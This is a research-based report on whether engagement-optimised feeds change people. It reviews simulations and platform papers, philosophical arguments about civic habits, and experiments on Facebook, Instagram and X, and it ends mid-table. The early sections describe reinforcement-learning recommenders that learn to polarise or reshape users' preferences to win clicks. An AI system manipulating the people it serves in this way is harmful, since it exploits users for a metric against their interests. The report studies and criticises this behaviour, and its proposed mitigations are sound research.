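Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They say that such a system exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not change people's preferences. The 20-session system above meets this definition, because it would show news instead if outrage could not agitate anyone.

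Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed recommended 30 articles to each of five users, who ranged from strongly left to strongly right. Each article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. They assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

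With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics from their clicks. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. It then showed them left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated new users, who were not part of its training, the same way. It showed the centrist user centrist articles throughout, since opposing articles had no useful effect on that user.

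The strategy depends on the assumption that opposing articles polarise people, which Kasirzadeh and Evans took from earlier research on social media and simplified heavily. If the assumption were false, the second quarter of the session would waste recommendations. The strategy also earned only about as many clicks as a crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten items and then stuck with whichever source had done best. A company could have given up the tampering and lost almost no clicks, but training repeatedly produced it.

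Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a short-sighted system with a long-horizon one on simulated users. These users gradually adopted whatever preferences seemed easiest to satisfy, given what they expected the feed to offer. Some preferences also made users' choices more predictable, so a system could get more engagement by moving users towards them. The long-horizon system drove almost all users to the same narrow set of preferences. The short-sighted system pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

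The researchers then judged users' choices against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed on a random feed. They also trained a third system that was rewarded equally on all three.

| System | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
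| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, rewarded on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system's items suited the preferences it had created in users, but had slightly negative value by the users' starting preferences. Rewarding the system on all three standards largely solved the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. That is below the short-sighted system's level, and the loss would matter to a company that sells attention.

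They also tried to forecast these changes before deployment. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how users would change on a new feed. The forecasts were imprecise but still ranked the long-horizon systems correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

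In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike trained 20 recommenders, none of which planned ahead, on a simplified simulation of a news feed. Every ten steps, they replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. A recommender can become more accurate because it predicts people better or because people become easier to predict. With copying, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, copying caused more drift only among those that were right more than 60% of the time.

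Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation by assuming that people always become more interested in the topics they are shown. They also assumed that people use the service more when it shows them topics they like. The experiment therefore shows only that selecting the best-performing recommenders can increase a change that is already happening, not that feeds change people.

A simpler test in the same paper isolates the mechanism. A program plays a game against its own previous move. A selfish move gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. Programs trained only on the current round learned to be selfish, as intended. When the researchers repeatedly copied the best performers from a large group, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up the half point to avoid the later loss, even though each was still trained only on the current round.

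### Why "do not change preferences" is not a usable rule

Any feed changes people to some extent. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the toy news feed and found that users' interests drifted even when recommendations were random. People also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. If someone takes up politics after a conversation with a friend, a system that keeps using their old profile will serve them badly.

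Keeping people's preferences the same can even be a form of manipulation. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models customers who learn their tastes by trying things. A seller can keep those customers' preferences the same by offering only goods that never surprise them, so that they go on buying without learning what else they might like.

Researchers have therefore proposed several baselines for judging how much change is acceptable. The simplest is the user's starting preferences. In the worked example, a calm user would value 20 sessions of outrage at 4.0 clicks and 20 sessions of news at 6.0, so this rule favours news. But if the user arrives already agitated, the same rule favours outrage indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". In their example, if a man who starts as a conspiracy theorist later loses interest in conspiracies by chance,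 the rule rewards the system for drawing him back in.

The 2022 simulation's other baseline was a random feed, a rough substitute for having no recommender. Its weakness is that it treats whatever content is available as neutral. In the worked example, a feed that chose between news and outrage by coin toss would agitate 93% of users within 20 sessions, so the outrage feed's 99.7% would hardly count as a shift by comparison.

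Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the system's incentive to change people, rather than prevent people from changing. They score each recommendation as if the user's preferences had developed along some default path, whatever the system showed. In one version, the default is that preferences stay as they are now. The system then gains nothing from agitating a calm user, but if something else agitates the user, it adjusts and shows outrage content. When they reran the toy feed, this slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained because accurate recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly. The method is therefore safe only if the changes a system causes by accident are mostly harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

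In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which every version of the person, changed or unchanged, must consider the system at least as good as no system. Nobody could object to a change that passed. But when the versions disagree strongly, the only system that passes may be one that does nothing. They compared eight objectives in all and found that each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical.

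*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move people from the path they would have followed under a reference feed. This allows gradual change, but someone has to choose the reference feed and the limit. The paper says the right reference depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

### What platforms say they optimise for

The evidence that recommender systems learn to gain by changing people comes entirely from simulations, as does the evidence that penalties or altered scoring can prevent it. In each simulation, the researchers set the rule for how users changed. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

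Whether real systems have the same incentive depends partly on how far ahead they optimise. *RecoMind* (2025) describes the traditional approach as "greedy one-step models" and says that switching an existing system to reinforcement learning is costly and risky. Several large platforms nevertheless report using longer-term objectives.

Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, states one of the most explicit long-term objectives. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal objective as a sum of the user's future return visits, with later visits counting for less. Return visits are too rare and too hard to attribute to particular images to reward directly, so the company rewards earlier signs of them, such as images the user saves or downloads later in the session. To find such signs,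 the team studied people who went from using Pinterest on at most one day a week to three or more, as about 4% of low-use users did. The company was therefore looking for behaviour that comes before a lasting change in users, although the data can't show that the behaviour caused the change.

Pinterest also gives extra weight to images that people engage with outside their established interests. In a test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%. This is a deliberate attempt to broaden what people do on the app, and many users would presumably welcome it. The new rewards are now used in Pinterest's home feed, related images, search and notifications. They use ordinary prediction rather than reinforcement learning, which the team considers difficult to deploy. *Save, Revisit, Retain*, a 2025 paper on Pinterest, reported no known reinforcement-learning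 system at Pinterest's scale that explicitly targeted long-term return visits while solving the attribution problem.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spotify system that recommends podcasts according to how much people listen to them over the following 60 days. It uses early listening to predict the rest, so new shows don't have to wait 60 days for a score. The system doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations for each person, but it can still favour a podcast that creates a lasting taste over one that satisfies an existing taste once. The listening data would not show whether the new interest was welcome.

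Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users, uses reinforcement learning. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a system that estimates the long-run value of connecting a viewer with a creator. In a test on a fifth of users, the system raised weekly retention by 0.021%, which the paper describes as highly significant for an app of that size. In *SaFRO* (2026), a new ranking for Kuaishou's search results increased retention by a growing margin over 60 days. The margin could have grown because the ranking was gradually changing people, or because people were gradually finding out that search had improved.

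YouTube has also published work on reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews its live tests, in which one component raised watch time by 0.85%. The survey notes that the method assumes recommendations change users over time, but that the tests did not show this caused the gain. The system also picked a wider range of videos, which could explain the gain by itself.

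### Can retraining and A/B tests do the same without planning?

Platforms regularly retrain their models on recent behaviour, which the feed has already influenced. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies this loop and describes how retraining can settle into an equilibrium, where the model fits the behaviour it helped to produce. In a later review, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which means finding existing patterns, from steering, which means changing people's behaviour. Both can make predictions more accurate.

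In the worked example, retraining a short-sighted system would make accidental agitation permanent, though retraining alone would not make the system seek it out. Suppose the system shows outrage in one session out of 20 to collect data. After 20 sessions, about 22% of its calm users will have become agitated. The retrained model will then correctly predict that these people click on outrage, and show them more of it.

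A/B tests could lead a company to choose a ranking that changes what users want, because they compare rankings by what happens later. Suppose a company shows news to half of its users and outrage to the other half, and outrage gets fewer clicks over the first three sessions but more over 20. The company will keep the news ranking if it counts clicks for only three sessions, but will switch everyone to outrage if it counts them for 20, although neither ranking is designed to maximise future clicks. A test of retention would also favour outrage if agitated people came back more often, but would protect users from it if agitation drove them away.

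Companies do choose rankings this way. Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) names time in the app and seven-day retention as its main measures. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025) reports how active users were over 30 days on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Netflix trains its recommender on plays and ratings, but according to Aridor and colleagues, it uses them as proxies for long-term retention.

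The length of the test mattered at Pinterest, as it did in Facebook's 2018 test. Pinterest first penalised images that people opened and closed within a second, and results on the home feed improved. But over a longer period, less active users became less engaged and less likely to return, so Wang and colleagues changed the rule for those users.

The comparison with Krueger's simulation has limits. In the simpler game, the unintended behaviour became more common with larger groups and more frequent copying. A company that compares a few hand-designed rankings, for a week or a month at a time, gives selection much less to work with. But its tests also lack the safeguard that worked in that game, which was to keep moving the programs between environments so that none benefited from changes it had caused. An ordinary A/B test keeps each user on one ranking throughout, so the ranking gets credit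 for whatever the user becomes. (The safeguard did not work well on the toy news feed.)

Users in the simulations often ended up with very narrow interests, but some data from real platforms look different. In *ConAlign* (2026), a change to Kuaishou's ranking raised both retention and the variety of people's interests, so selecting for retention doesn't have to narrow them. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok users spent only 22% of their viewing time over six months on their five most-watched topics. Their viewing was concentrated on any given day, but their favourite topics kept changing. This is evidence against people getting stuck on a few subjects, but it doesn't rule out a change in the tone they respond to. The agitated user in the example could keep clicking on outrage while moving from football to politics to celebrity divorces.

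## What is the argument that feeds train users instead of forming citizens?

The argument is that self-government depends on habits people acquire by practice, and that feeds take over much of this practice while building habits that mainly serve further use. None of the authors discussed below makes the whole argument, but several philosophers, a political scientist and a pope each defend part of it. It has six premises:

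1. Self-government needs citizens with certain knowledge, habits and dispositions. (Partly empirical and partly moral, since it depends on what self-government ought to be.)
2. People acquire these mainly by practice. (Empirical.)
3. Feeds now take up much of that practice. (Empirical.)
4. Feeds reward whatever predicts further use. (Empirical.)
5. The resulting habits weaken or crowd out civic ones. (Empirical.)
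6. The people who run or regulate feeds ought to prevent this. (Moral.)

Feeds can reward use without harming civic habits. For example, a man who checks a local news account every morning has a habit that benefits both the platform and his town.

### What self-government needs from citizens

The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that free institutions could fail because of the people living under them. A commentary published by Essential Scholars (2023) lists the failings he had in mind. People may be too lazy, careless or cowardly to defend their institutions, or so easily fooled that they give a leader the power to overturn them. They may also be too proud or violent to leave their private quarrels to the law. Most of these are failings of character, so even someone who knows the constitution well could have them.

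Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, draws a stronger conclusion in *Democracy's Discontent* (1996). He defends a republican view in which being free means sharing in self-government, which requires knowledge of public affairs and concern for the whole community. A government that wants free citizens therefore needs a "formative politics" that cultivates these qualities in them. Sandel contrasts this with a liberalism in which the state guarantees fair rules and leaves people to choose their own ends.

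In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrasts the sovereignty of consumers, who get what they choose for themselves, with the sovereignty of citizens, who settle public questions by exchanging reasons. The same person plays both roles. A woman might watch celebrity news every night and also vote to fund a public channel that shows documentaries. Her choices are consistent because she is answering different questions, one about her evening and the other about what her country should have. A feed's profile of her contains only her answer to the first. Sunstein also objects to taking consumers' tastes as given, because tastes depend partly on what people have had the chance to see.

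### Three standards for a good feed

How much citizens need depends on the theory of democracy. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) works out what three common theories imply for software that recommends news.

| Theory | What most citizens have to do | What a good recommender system does |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Vote, knowing enough to choose | Follows readers' interests, protects their privacy and gives them control |
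| Participatory | Take an active part in public life | Represents all significant groups, explains the background and moves people to act |
| Deliberative | Weigh opposing views and reconsider their own | Shows each person unfamiliar arguments in a calm, balanced tone |

Supporters of each theory would judge the angry council-meeting clip from the earlier ranking example differently. A liberal would not object to it if the viewer wanted to see it. A supporter of participatory democracy might welcome it, since Helberger allows for an emotional or even activist tone if it gets people involved. A deliberative democrat would prefer the explainer on the city budget, especially if it set out several points of view. Helberger also briefly discusses critical theories, which prioritise marginalised groups. Under these, the clip's value would depend on who was angry, because provocation can help people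 whom others ignore.

The liberal standard is the least demanding. Helberger describes the political scientist John Zaller's idea that news should work like a burglar alarm, alerting people to urgent problems instead of keeping them informed about everything. The rest of the time, they can watch entertainment. Even a narrow feed can be useful if it helps specialists learn more about their subject. Helberger calls this an "expertise bubble".

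Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic recommender system, so "bad for citizens" has no single meaning, and a critic has to say which theory of democracy the feed fails. Helberger places social media feeds closest to the liberal type and considers them legitimate if users can find political information elsewhere and the system respects their privacy and autonomy. Even a liberal has some grounds for complaint under the second condition, because the unwanted use found in the *Digital Addiction* experiment is hard to describe as an exercise of autonomy.

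The first premise therefore holds on all three theories, but what citizens must do ranges from responding to an occasional alarm to taking part in public life throughout the year.

### Learning by doing

The idea that people learn citizenship by practice comes largely from Mill. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he describes how private citizens benefit morally from taking part in public functions. They have to weigh interests that are not their own and, when claims conflict, follow a rule other than their own preferences. They usually work beside more experienced people, who supply them with reasons and strengthen their feeling for the general interest. Mill calls this a "school of public spirit".

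Even minor public offices can teach these lessons, according to the Online Library of Liberty's summary of Mill's chapter. Mill thought that without political participation, people would be like sheep grazing side by side while their masters ran things.

The American philosopher John Dewey saw democracy as a way of living together that people learn through shared activity. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he described a public as the people affected by dealings they had no part in. Suppose a new warehouse sends lorries past two hundred houses at night. The residents become a public in Dewey's sense only when they find out that their neighbours can't sleep either and start discussing what to do. For Dewey, citizens therefore need to practise communicating with each other as well as receive information.

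Recent writers worry that people lose skills when software does the practising for them. The Cosmos Institute essay *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* argues that people learn to deliberate by deliberating and living with the results. When a recommender system supplies ready-made options, people still choose, but they get less practice at working out what the options should be. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, applies the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term "moral deskilling" to feeds. Just as automation led to a decline in manual crafts, letting software select what people see may weaken their ability to look for other views and judge them.

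These accounts of how people learn are plausible, but none is backed by measurements. Comparing people who serve on committees with people who don't would prove little, because public-spirited people are more likely to volunteer. Jury service offers a better test, since courts summon people at random. If practice forms citizens, the people a court picked should later vote or volunteer more than those it didn't.

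Mill also thought that participation did people good, "if even rarely" undertaken. If he was right, the time people spend on feeds may matter less than critics suppose. Someone could scroll for two hours every evening and still learn what Mill had in mind from one week a year on a school admissions panel.

### How much civic practice do feeds take over?

The Cosmos Institute essay estimates that people worldwide spend five hours a day on social media, streaming video and music. If recommender systems steer two-thirds of that time, as the essay assumes, they steer about 3 hours 20 minutes a day, or roughly a fifth of waking life. This is a rough guess, and it includes listening to music while cooking, which hardly takes time away from civic activities such as town meetings.

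Time spent on a feed also doesn't necessarily replace civic practice. A man who now watches short videos after dinner may have given up quiz shows rather than meetings at his union branch. The premise is about losing activities like those meetings, so counting hours spent on feeds can't establish it.

Civic practice can also move onto feeds. If residents discuss the warehouse on Facebook instead of in a church hall, they may get less of what Mill described. In the hall they have to agree on a letter to the council, so each of them has to accept something they dislike, whereas two hundred people can comment on a post without deciding anything. But a Facebook group can also organise the meeting in the hall.

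Defenders of feeds point out that newspapers and television sold attention too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks selling attention is wrong in itself. It also makes it harder to blame feeds for any decline in civic life that began in the television era. But if television also kept people at home, that shows only that the complaint is older than social media, and feeds could still be making things worse.

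Feeds also differ from older media. A newspaper gave all its readers the same front page, and its editor couldn't see which paragraph made a particular reader pause. Helberger notes that people worried about a fragmented audience long before recommender systems existed. The new concerns, in her account, are that users often have less say over what the system selects for them, that they can't see how it selects, and that feedback loops can reinforce existing prejudices. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, a lecture on the political philosophy of computing, adds that such systems can monitor how people interact and adjust to it in real time.

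### What the rewards do to people's goals

The argument is broadly right that feeds rank posts higher when they predict further use. The main exceptions are the abusive and hyper-partisan political posts that platforms sometimes demote even though doing so loses them a few users.

In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter on artificial intelligence published in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV treats such rewards as a form of power. He writes that companies can use the traces people leave to profile them, predict what they will do and influence it, often without their full awareness. Platforms can also control people without prohibiting anything, through what he calls the "architecture of visibility". What a platform amplifies or hides, and rewards or penalises, shapes people's opinions and encourages conformity and self-censorship. A councillor who notices that her posts about drainage reach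 forty people and her insults reach four thousand learns that insults get more attention, even though no rule stops her from posting about drainage.

Leo XIV also writes that every technology shapes its users. He says this in a passage on education and AI, where he worries that quick answers may take away the desire to ask questions. He criticises the attention economy more directly, arguing that services designed to capture people's time exploit their weaknesses and erode their inner freedom, and that the people who design or finance these services are morally responsible.

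The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how rewards could change people's goals as well as their behaviour. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with two friends who had bought fitness trackers and, on a long European holiday, skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not reached their daily step targets. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than seeing their friends.

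Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, begins with someone whose values are rich and subtle. They enter a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, and the number comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen's examples include likes and retweets on Twitter. Numbers have an advantage because their clarity makes them easy to reason with and to use in justifying decisions to other people. A mother might start posting about a dangerous crossing because she wants the council to build a footbridge. A year later, she might be choosing topics by how many people will share them, and have stopped posting about the crossing because it is no longer news.

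Nguyen argues that people normally adjust their values in light of experience, but that someone who adopts a metric leaves that work to its designer and ends up buying their values "off the rack". According to the abstract for one of Nguyen's talks, Ohio State University's *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*, the designers usually have some outside institution's interests in mind. This matters for citizenship because people who govern themselves have to keep working out what they care about, alone and together.

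Value capture applies more to people who post than to people who only watch, because those who only watch have no score to raise. It could still indirectly affect the majority who only watch, by changing what politicians and journalists write for them. The evidence that value capture happens is limited, since the Twitter users who learned to post more outrage may have done so without changing their values.

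### Whether predictable users make poor citizens

The political scientist José Marichal (2025) worries about people who watch as well as people who post. In his account, users have an unwritten contract with the platforms, under which they give up some autonomy and the software spares them the effort of choosing. He borrows a distinction from machine learning between exploitation (using what has worked before) and exploration (trying something new). People need both, because someone who only exploits stops developing, and someone who only explores is too erratic for others to work with.

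Marichal argues that companies prefer users who exploit what is familiar, because they are easier to classify and sell to. But democracy needs people who offer opinions knowing they might be wrong, and who change their minds when others give them reason to. He thinks people who get used to relying on the familiar gradually lose this habit. They may eventually stop defending other people's rights and become politically active only when they feel threatened.

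Marichal's essay offers no data, and the evidence on what platforms reward is mixed. Pinterest deliberately promotes images outside people's established interests, and TikTok users' favourite topics keep changing, so companies can evidently profit from some kinds of exploration. But Marichal is concerned with people's willingness to revise their opinions, and switching from pottery to sailing doesn't show that. To test his claim, researchers would have to find out whether people with highly personalised feeds become less willing to revise an opinion.

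### Can adults choose for themselves?

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2025) argues that a feed often doesn't match what people would decide on reflection. He is answering the objection that adults can decide what to watch, and that critics only dislike their decisions. He relies on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about which desires to have, such as wanting to stop wanting cigarettes. A smoker may have both. For Brown, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse.

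Brown imagines a person who stops at a video for twelve seconds. They might enjoy such videos, think them a waste of time, or have missed this one because their spouse started talking. The system logs the same behaviour in every case, so Brown concludes that systems that rely on behaviour frustrate people's second-order desires by design.

This answers part of the objection, since people can't be said to have chosen what they would reject on reflection. But Brown is writing about authenticity, not citizenship. A woman may have thought hard about politics, decided that it makes her miserable, and set up her feed to show only gardens. She has reflected on what she wants, and the feed gives it to her. If she is a worse citizen as a result, it must be because of what she owes other people. On a liberal theory she may owe them very little. Helberger quotes the media scholar Jesper Strömbäck, who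 thinks it is too much to expect people in general to spend their lives keeping up with the news.

The objection therefore defeats the argument in cases like hers, unless one accepts a participatory or deliberative theory. It is weaker when applied to people who regret how they use their feeds, and to children, who haven't yet developed the judgement the objection relies on.

### Feeds also teach and mobilise

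Feeds can also help form citizens. In Brown's main example, a bisexual man called Hao has been with his wife for twenty years and has rarely thought about his attraction to men. His feed begins to show him posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people, and he starts to ask what that part of him means. Brown also cites a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who had a similar experience with recommendations from Netflix and Spotify. The recommendations prompted both of them to ask a question, which they answered for themselves instead of simply accepting what the software implied.

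Brown grants that feeds can aid self-understanding in this way, but he argues that they can also mislead. In his example, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and begins to avoid her relatives. The system actually chose the posts because of the part of London where she lives. Brown therefore wants systems to explain their recommendations, so that people like Farah don't try to overcome traits they don't have.

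Self-understanding can lead to political action when people discover that others share their situation. Helberger suggests that closed circles of like-minded people, which critics usually regard as a danger, can give marginalised groups the confidence to speak in public. Lazar also sees this benefit, and argues that societies need what Dewey called publics, which can hold powerful institutions to account. A feed can help a public form by directing many people's attention to the same problem at once. If the warehouse residents all see a neighbour's video of the lorries, and know that the others have watched it, they know whom to call.

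This is part of what Lazar calls communicative justice. When almost anyone can publish, attention becomes scarce, and a society has to ask how to distribute it fairly among people of equal standing. Lazar thinks people have an interest in being heard, learning what is true and acting together. Removing harmful posts one by one would not be enough to serve these interests. Feed designers also need some idea of what good public communication would be, including enough trust and tolerance for a public to hold together when its members disagree.

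The critic's claim therefore has to be about the net effect. Engagement ranking might help people find allies but also make it harder for them to live with opponents. It might bring a thousand people to a protest and leave none of them willing to serve on a committee afterwards. How a value model works doesn't determine the net effect, so this premise is the weakest of the six until researchers measure that effect. The experiments on political opinions, knowledge and participation bear directly on it.

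### Who has the right to form citizens?

Even if the empirical premises are all true, perhaps nobody has the right to act on them. Nobody elected the managers of a social media company to improve the public's character. If Meta announced which civic virtues it intended to teach, many people who dislike today's feeds would dislike the new ones more.

Lazar replies that platforms already govern their users, in the sense that they decide, apply and enforce the rules of a shared institution. They also can't avoid governing. A city's lawmakers can remain silent on most questions because people may do anything the law doesn't forbid, but a platform's users can do only what its designers have made possible. Something has to come first in a feed, and Lazar argues that there is no natural order to fall back on.

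A similar objection applies to governments. Many liberals hold that the state should be neutral between different ideas of the good life. Lazar distinguishes neutral outcomes from neutral justification. Neutral outcomes, in which every way of life does equally well, are impossible under any government. Neutral justification requires only that rulers give reasons that people with different values could accept. This is harder for a platform than for a government, partly because designers have many more decisions to make, and partly because providing the means to do something is closer to endorsing it than allowing it is.

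Choosing a chronological feed means deciding that its drawbacks are acceptable, even though it looks neutral. It favours people who post often, and it gives up the chance to draw attention to shared problems. Lazar accepts that it has one real advantage, which is that nobody at the company has to judge what a post is worth.

This reply shows that feeds can't be neutral, but not that companies have the right to form citizens, and Lazar's own view of authority suggests that they don't. Lazar imagines a city called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made breaking the rules impossible. It needs no police, but its residents could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide. If a private company ran the city, Lazar writes, its authority would be "deeply morally suspect". People who govern others need authorisation from them, and have to apply rules openly and consistently, answer for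 mistakes and leave room for resistance.

The moral premise is easier to defend in a weaker form. A company can stop rewarding a habit without telling anyone what to read. Facebook did this when it cut the weight of the angry face to zero, and users could still post and press angry faces. Nudging a sports fan towards political news, as Helberger's participatory system might do, is more paternalistic, because it replaces the fan's judgement about how to spend an evening with someone else's. Helberger recognises that such nudges raise difficult questions about the line between education and manipulation. She suggests that public service media are better suited than social media platforms to the more demanding kinds of recommendation. Voters also have at least some control over the purpose of public broadcasters.

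Governments already form citizens through schools, and few liberals object to teaching children how a law is made. The Cosmos Institute essay also points out that laws, schools and markets all steer people's choices, so steering can't be wrong in itself. Steering adults is harder to justify. Sunstein's distinction offers one way to justify it, since people may vote, as citizens, for rules that limit what they are offered as consumers. Such rules aren't paternalistic towards those who voted for them, but they also apply to the outvoted minority, so the majority still owes that minority a reason.

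Much of what Leo XIV recommends avoids the problem because it works outside the feed. His "ecology of communication" includes public rules that protect personal data and make it clearer how platforms select content. It also includes serious journalism, places for debate, stronger organisations between the individual and the state, and teaching people to use digital tools critically. A society could adopt most of this programme without deciding what anyone's feed should contain, and doing so would give people more places to practise.

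### What would settle the empirical questions

Researchers could test whether feeds displace civic practice by paying randomly chosen people to use feeds less and recording what they do with the time. They would need to follow participants for at least a year, because a town may hold only a few meetings that matter to any one resident. The premise would look much stronger if participants went back to the choir and the residents' association, but it would look false for adults like them if they turned to television and attended no more meetings than before.

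The conflict between habits is harder to test, because the ranking is only one part of a feed. A good experiment would compare people using an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed and no feed. If people with the engagement-ranked feed lost civic habits and those with the chronological feed didn't, the ranking would be the cause. If both groups lost them equally compared with people who had no feed, changing the ranking would not help much, and the complaint would apply to feeds in general.

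Researchers should choose what to measure according to the theory of democracy they are using, and the same feed could meet one theory's standard but not another's. For a liberal, it may be enough to check whether people learn before they vote that the local hospital is about to close. A supporter of participatory democracy would count how many people went to the public meeting about it. A deliberative democrat would ask each participant to explain the other side's case, and then ask the other side whether the explanation was fair.

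## Do feed algorithms change political opinions and hostility?

In two large experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to an engagement-ranked or a chronological feed and then asked about their politics. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, the type of feed made no detectable difference to people's opinions or to affective polarisation, the gap between their warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. On X in 2023, switching to the engagement-ranked feed moved several opinions to the right but left affective polarisation unchanged. In a third experiment, also on X, moving hostile posts up or down the feed changed people's feelings about the other party.

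### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Guess and colleagues (2023), a team of academics and Meta researchers, compared users who kept the usual ranked feed with users who got a chronological one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, before and after the US presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Meta recruited adults through invitations at the top of their feeds and asked them to complete five surveys (Iyer, 2023).

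The chronological group used both apps less and spent some of the time saved on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from opposing sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content there fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

Guess and colleagues found no significant shift in affective polarisation, or in how far apart the two sides stood on the issues. Their experiment was large enough to detect an average shift in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to the 51st percentile.

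In another experiment from the same project, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. A further experiment from the project removed all reshared posts. This reduced untrustworthy sources from 6.2% to 2.5% of the news people saw, but polarisation again did not change significantly.

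One reason may be that politics makes up little of a Facebook feed. About 14% of what people with the usual ranking saw was political, and about 3% was uncivil. Halving the uncivil content therefore removes only one or two posts in every hundred.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison changed during the experiment. Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, some of which ranked unreliable news and inflammatory posts lower. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that the published study had not reported these measures. Using another dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

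The emergency measures may explain part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage over the chronological feed. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed. If the measures caused the whole 24% drop and affected only the ranked feed, the difference under Facebook's normal ranking would have been about 22%, and roughly half of the apparent advantage would have been temporary. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the periods did not match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in false election stories may have hidden an even larger drop.

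Meta has not published the full list of measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to how likely software rated it to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely would lose 60% of its distribution. Another, which Meta withdrew on 30 November, demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud.

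*Science*, which had published the original study, printed the criticism alongside an editorial. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that the editorial said the emergency measures might have affected the paper's conclusions. Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their results and note that they had always described them more cautiously than Meta did. Their paper warned that a different ranking might give different results. But *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of industry influence on this research, objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

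The experiment may have missed harm that the ordinary ranking does to attitudes, because it compared a chronological feed with an unusually calm ranked feed. The timing limits this concern, since the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November. Participants answered the attitude questions in early November on average, about six weeks into the experiment, so a typical participant had seen most of those six weeks' posts before the drop began. Measures that Meta introduced earlier in the autumn could matter more, but most of their dates aren't public.

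### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the experiment. At the start, 76% used the ranked For You feed and 24% used the chronological feed. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks between July and September.

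Some people therefore had to switch feeds while others kept theirs. This created two experiments, one on switching the ranking on and the other on switching it off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and kept it, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
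|---|---|---|
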